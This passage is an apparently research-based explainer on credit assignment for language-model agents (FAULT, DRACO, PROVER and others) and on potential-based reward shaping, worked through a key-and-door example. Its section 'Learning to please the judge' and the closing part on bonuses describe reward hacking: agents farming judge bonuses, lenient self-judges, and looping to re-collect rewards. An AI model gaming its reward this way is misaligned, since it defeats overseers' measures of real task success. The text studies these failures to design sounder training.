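where λ sets the strength. The sum cannot exceed 1, and P always stays below the difference in reward between success and failure. Each step's share δₜ of this penalty is proportional to the prices of the errors found there. The advantage combines a comparison across the whole group with GiGPO's comparison at the same state:

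Aₜ = [R − δₜ − group mean] + ω [γᵀ⁻ᵗR − δₜ − mean at the same state]

Every token in step t gets Aₜ as the multiplier of its ∇ log π. (The update also limits how far the policy can move at once.)

Suppose the diagnosis of the four key-and-door rollouts flags one error in each keyless run, leaving the key, and none in the other two. One error in three steps, with an error weight of 1 and λ = 0.6, gives a penalty of 0.2, all of it on the first step. With ω = 1 and no discounting, taking the key scores +0.63, and leaving it scores −1.77 in the failed run and +0.23 in the lucky one. Without the penalty, leaving the key would have scored +0.5 in the lucky run, the same as taking it. The diagnosis doesn't help with the keyless agents' corridors, where going right still scores +0.78 and going left −1.22.

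The penalty matters most when all the outcomes in a group are the same. If all four doors had opened, GRPO would give every step zero, while FAULT would give −0.27 for leaving the key and +0.13 for taking it. About 60% of the training groups on ALFWorld had identical outcomes. FAULT produced a usable signal in 95% of all groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues' measure.

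The penalties are based on correlations, so an error that usually follows the decisive mistake is penalized too. This may be common. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 6,967 agent mistakes and found that invalid actions were the most frequent kind but mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT succeeded on 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same diagnosis-trained starting point. On search questions with at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8%, below GiGPO's 46.5%.

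### DRACO: dividing a rubric's verdicts among the steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks for which no program can check success. A judge, GPT-5.4, reads each task's instruction and the group's rollouts, then writes criteria for the task. For a request to follow certain artists on a music service, one criterion is that the agent removes duplicates first. The method drops criteria that every rollout met. For each remaining criterion, the judge marks each rollout as pass, fail or not applicable and cites the steps responsible.

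With p passes and f fails, the reward of a run is

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

GRPO's formula turns these rewards into an advantage A for each run. The quality Qⱼ of step j is the fraction of passes among the criteria that cite it, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight wⱼ is Qⱼ if A is positive and 1 − Qⱼ if A is negative, so good steps get most of the credit in a good run and bad steps most of the blame in a bad one. If step j has nⱼ tokens and all the steps together have N, each token in step j gets the advantage

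aⱼ = A × N wⱼ / (nⱼ Σ w)

The policy gradient uses aⱼ in place of A. The sum of aⱼ × nⱼ over all steps is A × N, the total that GRPO would have applied to the run. A step's share of that total depends on its weight, not its length.

Suppose the key-and-door task has two criteria: the agent picked up the key (citing the first step), and the door opened (citing the last). The runs with the key get a reward of 1, the failed run −1 and the lucky run 0, which gives the lucky run an advantage of −0.30. In the lucky run, leaving the key has a weight of 1, the corridor 0.5 and the door 0. If all steps are equally long, leaving the key scores −0.60, the corridor −0.30 and the door 0. DRACO therefore discourages leaving the key in the lucky run, while FAULT only reinforces it less. The corridor step still gets undeserved credit, because in the other three runs it inherits the quality of the steps around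 it. Summed over the group, going right in the corridor scores +0.60 and going left −0.60.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, a 27-billion-parameter agent trained with DRACO completed 85.3% of the standard test tasks. It completed 82.1% when trained with DRACO minus the step-level credit, and 80.0% when trained on the benchmark's own success checks. When all tasks shared one fixed rubric, step-level credit added only 0.8 points, probably because general criteria seldom identify particular steps. Gandhi and colleagues note that such gains do not establish that credit goes to the right steps, since an agent can also improve when credit is redistributed wrongly.

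### Cited turns and recovered clues

The agents in *Self-Credit* do searches that outgrow the model's context, so they periodically replace their history with a summary. In each summary, they must cite the turns that supplied critical evidence. If the run succeeds, *Self-Credit* normally multiplies a cited turn's GRPO advantage by a fixed factor. The factor is larger if similar turns are cited in at least two successful runs and no failed ones, and the turn gets no boost if a similar turn is also cited in a failed run. Turns that are cited at least twice, and only in failed runs, can get a stronger penalty.

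This comparison relies on the same outcomes as GRPO, so it can't remove the effect of luck. If all four key-and-door agents cited their corridor, the right corridor would get the largest boost, because both agents that took it happened to succeed. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the best other method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. Those leads amount to about seven and five of the 83 test questions.

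Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, give the judge more to go on. For each training question, a model that knows the answer searches the web for the intermediate facts that lead to it. A question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe yields six such clues, including the company that bought the brand and that company's founder. A judge then scores every step of a rollout from a base of 1:

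| What the step does | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the right answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

Scores stay between 0 and 2. In one failed run on the CeraVe question, the agent linked an ingredient to the brand at step 22 (scored 1.8), abandoned the brand for a wrong candidate at step 56 (0.2), and gave the wrong answer at step 64 (0). Nearly 10% of the steps in failed runs scored above 1, and about 4% of the steps in successful runs scored below 1.

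Lu and colleagues first use these scores to weight steps during imitation learning, so that a step scoring 2 counts about seven times as much as one scoring 0. They then use the scores in place of the outcome reward in GRPO. Each step's advantage is its own standardized score plus a quarter of the next step's, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on. Their 4-billion-parameter agent reached 37.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, compared with 33.5% for ordinary GRPO from the same starting point.

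### How often a judge finds the decisive step

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested where FAULT's penalties fall in 300 failed trajectories. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, marked the decisive error in each without seeing the penalties. FAULT put its largest penalty on exactly the marked step in 82 trajectories, and GiGPO did so in 21. The researchers also ranked the steps of each trajectory by penalty and averaged 1/rank for the marked step, allowing an error of one step. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266, while GRPO was close to random. GiGPO's largest penalty usually came several steps after the marked error.

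But since a language model supplied the reference, the test partly measures whether two models that read transcripts agree. Results are worse on benchmarks with independent labels. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the first widely used one, Who&When, which contains 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the *decisive error* in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best method, in which GPT-4o read the log one step at a time, found the exact step 14.2% of the time. On logs of more than 90 steps, all methods scored close to zero.

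Later work has raised the scores, mostly through better procedures. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) statistically compares repeated executions of a task. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model identifies which earlier results each step used, then traces the failure back. Rahman and colleagues collected long runs of single agents and had people mark the first mistake in each. *VERSE* (2026) uses 1,354 runs, each with one deliberately inserted fault.

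| Failures | Source | Method | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o, step by step | 14.2% | – |
| Who&When | *Who is Introducing the Failure?* | repeated executions | 29.4% | – |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | three 2026 models, whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | the same models with dependency maps | 48.9–52.7% | 55.4–57.1% |
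| Long software runs | Rahman and colleagues | best of six leading models | 26.8% | – |
| Long computer-use runs | Rahman and colleagues | best of six leading models | 32.3% | – |
| Inserted faults | *VERSE* | model as supervisor | 36.9% | 57.3% |

Newer models do only a little better than GPT-4o when they read a whole log at once. GPT-4o scored about 10%, and the three newer models scored at most 17.9%. One of the three, Qwen3.8-Max, which is the judge in the FAULT comparison, scored 15.8%. It may do better on ALFWorld's simpler, single-agent runs, but its judgments there are not a firm standard for comparison.

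The newer models' scores nearly triple if answers one step away from the fault count as correct, so these models often seem to understand the failure but name a neighbouring step. In VERSE, the supervisor consistently picked the message after the fault when the fault was something missing, such as a deleted edit. A one-step error would hardly matter to a person debugging the agent, but it would make a training method penalize the wrong action.

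Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed, so the labels have a causal basis. Deng and colleagues' three models found the exact step about 70% of the time when reading the runs directly, and up to 80.3% with dependency maps. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors are often recognizable as insertions. In the two agent systems that record reasoning, a classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the two, choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. These two systems and a third contributed 211 of Deng and colleagues' 300 test runs.

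Training can improve a model's ability to locate the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained on human labels, did this better than all six leading models, and *AgenTracer* (2025) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model on Who&When. Human annotators agreed fairly well about first mistakes (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73), so arbitrary labels alone don't explain the low scores.

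### Learning to please the judge

A language model that judges steps from a transcript may reward steps that look useful but aren't, and training will then produce more of them. This risk is greatest in DRACO, where the judge's scores are the whole reward and no outcome is used to check them.

Using the agent as its own judge makes this worse. Gandhi and colleagues took a training run judged by GPT-5.4 and rescored it using the agent's own model from each stage of training. The agent's model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. Its rate of false passes rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. This leniency could not raise the agent's reward, because GPT-5.4's verdicts set it. In a separate run where a stricter version of the self-judge set the reward, the agent completed 81.1% of the standard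 tasks, about four percentage points fewer than with GPT-5.4 as judge.

ABSeeker's judge scores each step separately, so an agent could apparently earn +0.8 again by verifying a clue it already has. The basic form of TRACE avoids this because its credits add up to the total progress. Lu and colleagues' agent made longer searches than the one trained with GRPO. It also answered more questions correctly, so the extra steps weren't all padding.

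FAULT limits the damage in two ways. The cap on penalties keeps every success ahead of every failure when the group is compared, and the policy gradient leaves out the text of the diagnoses, so the agent can't directly learn to report fewer errors. The agent's recall of broad error types, measured against the original teacher's diagnoses, rose from 0.66 to 0.71 during training. In Self-Credit, an agent might cite every turn, but this would only make the credit uniform again and bring no extra reward.

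### Checking a judgment by rerunning

The best reply to the objection is to let the judge choose where to look and let the environment decide the credit. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PROVER. It applies to groups in which some but fewer than half of the rollouts succeed. A judge compares one success with the failures and proposes a segment of at most four turns that may explain the difference. PROVER restores the states just before and just after the segment, runs eight fresh continuations from each, and calculates

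Δ = success rate after the segment − success rate before it

If Δ is positive, the method adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment. Otherwise the judge's proposal has no effect.

If the judge proposes taking the key, Δ averages 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, with a standard error of about 0.21. If it proposes the corridor after the key, the true difference is zero, but Δ is positive by chance in 32% of checks. The estimate of Δ is unbiased, but because the method ignores negative results, these errors don't cancel, and the corridor gets an average bonus of about 0.05.

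On search questions, 19.5% of randomly chosen segments had a positive Δ, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments that four different judges chose. So the judges find steps that matter far more often than random choice does, by a test that doesn't depend on labels.

Both the judge and the check contribute to the results. The 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 60.1% with GRPO and 64.4% with PROVER across ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions. Using the same number of extra rollouts for ordinary GRPO gave 59.8%, and checking random segments gave 59.7%. A method that used the same judge model to score every action directly, without reruns, reached 62.3%. With a 2-billion-parameter agent, this unchecked method scored 54.3%, barely above GRPO's 54.1%, while PROVER scored 59.4%.

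The checks add little overhead because there are few of them. PROVER generated 2% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld, where most groups soon succeed too often to qualify for checks, and 17% more on search questions. Training steps took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on search questions. A method that reran from fixed points throughout every successful run in the eligible groups used 78% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld and took twice as long. PROVER's judge cost 4 to 11 cents per training step, compared with about $16 for DRACO's judge, a larger model that scores every rollout. DRACO's judging cost fell to $3 when the agent judged itself.

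PROVER checks only claims that a step helped. Checking a mistake that FAULT reports would require restoring the state before it and trying something else, which neither method does. When the state can't be restored, a rerun is impossible, but FAULT's quotation check still works. That check is weak because 95.4% of the teacher's error reports passed it, and a match shows only that the quoted words occur in the step, not that the step was a mistake.

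## Reward shaping that keeps the best policy the same

In DRACO and ABSeeker, a judge's scores replace the task's reward, so a mistaken judge can change which policy earns the most reward. *Reward shaping* keeps the task's reward and adds rewards at intermediate steps to speed up learning. These added rewards can also mislead an agent, but in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the designer misjudges which steps matter.

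### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which usually reflects how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, the trainer adds this reward to the task's own:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding these rewards does not change the set of optimal policies.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a run of n steps:

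Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. If the potential is zero in the state where the run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence this term, which depends only on the starting state. The expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

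The same sum works from any later state, so for every policy

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark the values with shaping. The difference between Q and V stays the same, so shaping doesn't change any action's advantage. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. It also follows that if a neural network can't represent the optimal policy, the best policy it can represent remains its best.

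Because the shaping rewards cancel, an agent also gains nothing from them by circling back to a state it has already visited. A plain bonus for every step towards the goal, by contrast, can make such circling worthwhile.

### Two potentials for the key

Suppose the key-and-door task has no discounting, and we set the potential to 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the agent has tried the door. Alternatively, we can use each state's value as its potential: 0.5 at the start, 0.9 with the key, 0.1 without it and 0 at the end. The table shows the agent's reward at each step, including shaping.

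| Potential | Run | Key decision | Corridor | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for holding the key | key, door opens | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| | key, door stays shut | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| | no key, door opens | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| | no key, door stays shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the state | key, door opens | +0.4 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| | key, door stays shut | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
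| | no key, door opens | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.5 |
| | no key, door stays shut | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With the simple potential, the agent gets 0.5 as soon as it takes the key and loses it again at the door, so the totals are the same as without shaping. With the value as the potential, the rewards equal an accurate critic's temporal-difference errors, so the reward for each decision is its true advantage. Every total is then lower than without shaping by 0.5, the potential of the starting state.

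These values are for an agent that takes the key half the time. If we used the values of the best policy instead, the start would be worth 0.9, so taking the key would give a reward of 0 and leaving it would give −0.8. An agent that considered only its next reward would then choose correctly.

Nobody knows the optimal values before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues estimated them for a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly the number of steps still needed, with a minus sign. They also tried half that potential. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they estimated the remaining steps from the share of subgoals still to be reached.

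### Why other bonuses are unsafe in general

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the task, potential differences are the only added rewards guaranteed to keep the best policy the same. For any other added reward, there is some environment and some task reward where the addition makes a suboptimal policy score best. Multiplying the task's reward by a positive constant also keeps the best policy the same.

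Other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks. If we gave the agent 0.5 for taking the key and never took it back, taking the key would still be the best choice. But suppose the room also had an access card that opens the door 95% of the time, and the agent could carry only one of the two. The card would be the better choice, because it would earn 0.95 on average and the key 0.9. With the bonus, the key would earn 1.4 and the agent would learn to take it. If we took the 0.5 back at the door, the card would again be the better choice.

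A designer who knows the environment can therefore use a wider range of bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

### Shaping as a baseline

The benefit of shaping depends on how the trainer turns rewards into updates. In a *Monte Carlo* policy gradient, the trainer multiplies ∇ log π for each action by the sum of the rewards that followed it. Shaping changes that sum from Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), by the same cancellation as before. The potential acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return that depends on the state but not on the action. A baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average, because the terms ∇ log π(a | s), weighted by the policy's probabilities, add up to zero in every state.

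In the fifty-fork version of the task, the first section's baseline of 0.5 gave each fork a variance of 0.0625. Using the state's value as the potential changes the factor R − 0.5 at the forks to R − 0.9 for an agent with the key and R − 0.1 for an agent without it. This lowers the variance per fork to 0.0225 and the number of rollouts needed to make the noise as small as the signal from 79 to 29. An accurate critic used as a baseline would reduce the variance by the same amount.

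To remove the rest of the noise, the trainer would have to credit each action only with its immediate shaped reward. But the theorem's guarantee applies to the whole return, and this shortcut ignores later rewards, including the repayment at the end. If the designer had mistakenly given the potential of 0.5 to agents without the key, the immediate reward would favour leaving the key behind.

### Why GRPO cancels the shaping

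GRPO adds up the rewards of each rollout before it compares the rollouts in a group. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so correct shaping lowers each total by the same Φ(s₀). The group's mean also falls by Φ(s₀) and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the shaping has no effect on the scores. In the group of four from the first section, every score stays the same with either of the two potentials.

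Shaping does have an effect if each token gets its own shaping reward. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token answer in which the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The shaping rewards are +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so spreading the sum over the answer changes nothing. But applying each reward to its own token makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. This update weights each token by its immediate reward rather than its return, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the fact that the rewards cancel doesn't prove the update is harmless.

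Normalization can also make a small shaping reward dominate the update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) uses GRPO to compare the separate rewards of all the steps in a group, up to 200 steps from four rollouts. If every rollout fails, shaping may account for most of the variation between steps. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales up the shaping rewards even if their coefficient is small, so reducing the coefficient gives little protection. The measured normalized scores reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, whereas comparing four whole rollouts can't produce a score above 1.73.

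### Shaping as a set of initial guesses

For one class of learners, shaping amounts to a different starting point. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects an entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but has Φ(s) added to all its initial estimates for each state s. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections. The terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s), which the first learner gets as a reward, are already present in the second learner's estimates of the next state and the current one.

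The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses actions by comparing their values. Nearly all the usual rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest value, usually taking that action but sometimes choosing at random, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the differences between the values. The proof extends to other temporal-difference methods.

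A potential of 0.5 for holding the key thus has the same effect as initially guessing that every action taken while holding it is worth 0.5. Experience later replaces the guess with 0.9. Wiewiora concluded that with a table of states, setting the initial values is simpler than changing the rewards. A language model trained with GRPO has no such table, so this shortcut isn't available.

### The conditions

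The potential must be zero wherever a run can end. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, attribute this condition for finite episodes to Grześ (2017). Without it, the sum retains the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which the agent can influence through the final state and the number of steps. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to circuit design, illustrates the problem. Every run starts from an empty layout, so the starting potential is constant, but the final potential depends on the finished layout. The proof in *PhysEDA* shows that shaping affects two runs equally if they end in the same layout, a much weaker guarantee than preserving the order of all policies.

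If a run never ends, the potential must be bounded so that γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) applies this argument to robots by treating each run as endless. But real runs are finite, and after 100 steps with γ = 0.99, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is still 37% of the final potential.

The discount in the shaping formula must also match the one the trainer uses to add up rewards. If a GRPO trainer sums rewards without discounting but uses γ = 0.99 in the formula, an agent that carries the key past fifty forks loses 0.005 for each of the 51 states in which it holds the key. Its total reward for succeeding is then 0.745, less than the 1 it would get for succeeding by luck without the key.

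Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the optimal policies stay the same even if the potential changes during training. The shaping rewards still cancel if the amount added when the agent reaches a state equals the amount subtracted when it leaves. A trainer that reuses old experience has to ensure that updating the potential doesn't make these two amounts unequal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that learned critics and reward normalization can also affect the guarantee.

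Some methods use the formula to compute advantages instead of extra rewards. *PGPO* (2026) estimates a state's potential from the rollouts in a group that passed through it, then takes the differences in potential as advantages. This resembles GraphHCA and may give useful credit, but the invariance theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem is about rewards from a potential that doesn't depend on the runs it is used to score.

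### Potentials scored by models

A language model can supply the potential, so a designer doesn't have to write a formula for it. This is attractive because the model's errors can't change the optimal policy if the theorem's conditions hold.

Müller and Kudenko do this for simulated robots that open doors, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. They show a vision-language model two images and ask which is closer to the goal. A smaller network learns from the answers to score any image, and they use its score, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, as the potential. This keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so the agent still gets a positive reward for reaching the goal after the potential is subtracted. They set the potential to zero in terminal states and recalculate the shaping rewards of stored experience after every update to the network.

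The models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, were often wrong. They picked the right image in 48% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, while always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tasks that used the larger model, it picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Even so, the shaped agents learned faster than agents with only the goal reward on the five tasks where the model's accuracy was above chance, and slightly faster on the two where it wasn't. Adding such a learned score directly to the goal reward, without taking differences, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks.

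Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. They claim that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, but their method violates the conditions for this in two places.

One problem is that the final potential is not subtracted at the end of the run. They check the claim that shaping keeps the best policy the same on a task with three states, where the optimal policy reaches the goal in two steps and is worth 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover final potential. It did no harm in their four test cases. But if the final potential were −2 and the starting potential 0, the route to the goal would be worth −0.72, less than the −0.47 for going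 back and forth forever. The model's scores are never negative, so in practice the leftover term would be a bonus for finishing in a state with a high score.

The other is the change of subgoal. Suppose the agent takes the key and its score for "get the key" rises from 0 to 1. The next shaping reward starts from its score for "open the door", which might be 0.2. The drop of 0.8 is never subtracted, so the agent keeps it as extra reward. To make the rewards cancel, the formula would have to score the next state under the new subgoal. Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off in their training runs because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they did not test the effect on learning.

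### TACO: a difference that isn't paid back

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or zoom. They interrupt each run before the tool call and make the agent give its best answer, then do so again after it has used the tool and reasoned about the result. A checker scores each answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none. The value of the tool call is

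Δ = score after the tool − score before it

They observe that this is a difference of potentials, with the score as the potential, and cite the invariance theorem. They say the theorem supports the form of their signal but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because GRPO normalizes Δ across the group and the interrupted answer only approximates the value of the state. The method also ignores negative values of Δ and relies on the final-answer reward to penalize those tool calls.

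TACO also omits part of full shaping, which would reward the agent for reaching a state in which it already knows the answer and subtract the same amount later. TACO only subtracts it. Suppose two rollouts both end with the right answer. One agent already had it before using the tool, so Δ is 0. The other was wrong until it used the tool, so Δ is +2. After normalization they score −1 and +1, and TACO applies these scores to all the tokens, including the reasoning before the tool call. This signal therefore favours the agent that started out wrong. Its weight is only 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, which limits the effect. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier agent of its kind, so the signal may be useful without being neutral.

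### A bonus on the final answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, train a model to score the quality of a chain of reasoning, then use the score q, between 0 and 1, in GRPO. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

0.8 + 0.2q

The paper presents a proof that adding its bonus to the reward preserves the optimal policies. The proof defines a potential for every partial answer and adds up the differences between successive potentials. Since the potential of the question alone is zero, the sum equals the potential of the complete answer, which is used as the bonus. But the reward-shaping theorem requires the potential of the complete answer to be zero. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which is not yet determined while the model is still reasoning.

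The bonus can change which policy is best. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.2 earns 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756 on average, which is less than the 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 earned by a policy that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.9. If a policy could answer every question correctly, the bonus would only affect which of the always-correct policies is best, which is closer to what Zhang, Li and colleagues intend.

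If the bonus had met the condition, GRPO would have cancelled it and training would have been the same as without it. So the observed effect comes from changing the objective. The change improved the paper's own measure, average accuracy, by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points over training on correctness alone, across three models and two groups of benchmarks.

### AtomicRL: no repayment at the end

*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on long jobs made up of several subtasks. The potential is roughly the fraction of the job completed, as estimated by a small network. The method uses the standard formula for most steps but sets the shaping reward to zero on the last one, including when time runs out. The robot therefore keeps the potential it has built up as reward. If it completes three of four subtasks and then fails, it keeps about 0.75, before discounting and the weight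 on shaping.

With a weight of 1 and no discounting, a policy that always completed exactly three of the four subtasks would earn 0.75. A policy that finished the whole job 30% of the time and otherwise achieved nothing would earn about 0.6, even though only this policy ever succeeds.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reduce the weight of their shaping reward as training proceeds, because they suspect that permanent progress rewards distract from the final success. They don't claim that the shaping preserves the best policy, but if the weight reaches zero, the last part of training uses the original reward. In an ablation on the LIBERO-LONG robot tasks, their method for limiting the spread of blame between subtasks had a success rate of 87.8% without progress rewards, 89.0% with a constant weight and 89.6% with a declining one. If the ablation used the same 500 trials as their main tests, the constant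 and declining weights differ by three trials, too few to show that the declining weight helped.

### What can still go wrong in training

Even if a shaping reward meets every condition, an agent may learn more slowly with it or never find the best policy. Hounwanou and colleagues note that the theorem describes which policies are optimal, not how long an algorithm takes to reach them.

Suppose a Q-learner in the key-and-door task starts with all its estimates at zero, and we mistakenly give a potential of 0.5 to agents without the key. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to initially guessing that every action without the key is worth 0.5. If the learner leaves the key behind on its first attempt, its estimate for leaving it rises above zero. Experience then lowers this estimate towards 0.1 but never to zero. The estimate for taking the key is still zero, so a learner that always chooses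 the action with the highest estimate will never try it. The theorem guarantees that taking the key is the best choice in the shaped task, but this learner needs some random exploration to discover it.

Wiewiora raises the same problem for larger tasks. If the initial estimates are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially.

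In a Monte Carlo policy gradient, a bad potential doesn't change the average update but can add a lot of noise. If we raised the potential for holding the key to 10, the factor at each fork would be R − 10, and the variance per fork in runs with the key would be about 20.7 instead of 0.0225. Averaging out the noise would take roughly 900 times as many rollouts.

Müller and Kudenko tested how wrong potentials affect learning. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that had the right answers but gave wrong ones at a fixed rate, then trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the labels were right. With fewer than half right, they tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping. Even with every label wrong, they eventually learned the task and finished ahead of the agents without shaping, possibly because any shaping reward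 made them explore more. Whether the worst labels appeared to help or hurt therefore depended on how long the agents were trained.

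## Reward shaping that changes what the agent learns to do

Many trainers use bonuses simpler than a difference of potentials. They reward the agent for something that looks like progress and never subtract that reward later. Such a bonus can speed up learning, but it can also make another behaviour earn more reward than completing the task.

### How a bonus for the key can mislead the agent

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task gets 0.5 every time it picks up the key, and it can drop the key and pick it up again. If it picks up the key once and tries the door, it earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 on average. If it picks up the key three times and never leaves the room, it earns 1.5.

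This is a *loop*, and whether it keeps the agent from the door altogether depends on the time available. Suppose there is no deadline and the trainer discounts rewards by γ per step. For an agent holding the key, walking to the door is worth 0.9γ. Dropping the key and picking it up again forever is worth

0.5(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = 0.5γ / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth more whenever γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of only 0.018 per pickup would keep the agent in the room.

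With a deadline, the agent gets the most reward by delaying the finish. If it has 21 steps, it should pick up the key ten times and leave just in time to try the door, for an average total of 5 + 0.9 = 5.9. It still succeeds 90% of the time, so a trainer who watches only the success rate would miss the problem, but every run takes seven times as long as it should.

Bonuses can also favour safe but useless steps. Suppose a judge gives a bonus of 0.05 for every step without a mistake. Checking that the key is still there is never a mistake, so an agent that checks twenty times earns 1, the same as it would for opening the door.

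Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may make it prefer a milestone to the goal. If the agent must choose between the key and the access card, and the card opens the door 5 percentage points more often, any bonus above 0.05 for the key leads the agent to choose the key, even though the card is better.

### The bicycle that rode in a loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start. At first the program got a reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again.

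If the bicycle circles on a path 50 metres across, half of each lap brings it about 50 metres closer to a distant goal, and the other half takes it 50 metres back. If the trainer rewards every metre gained but doesn't penalise metres lost, 20 laps bring about as much reward as riding 1,000 metres to the goal. Penalising lost metres at the same rate would reduce the net reward for each lap to zero. Without discounting, this is the same as shaping the reward with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that were not differences of potentials.

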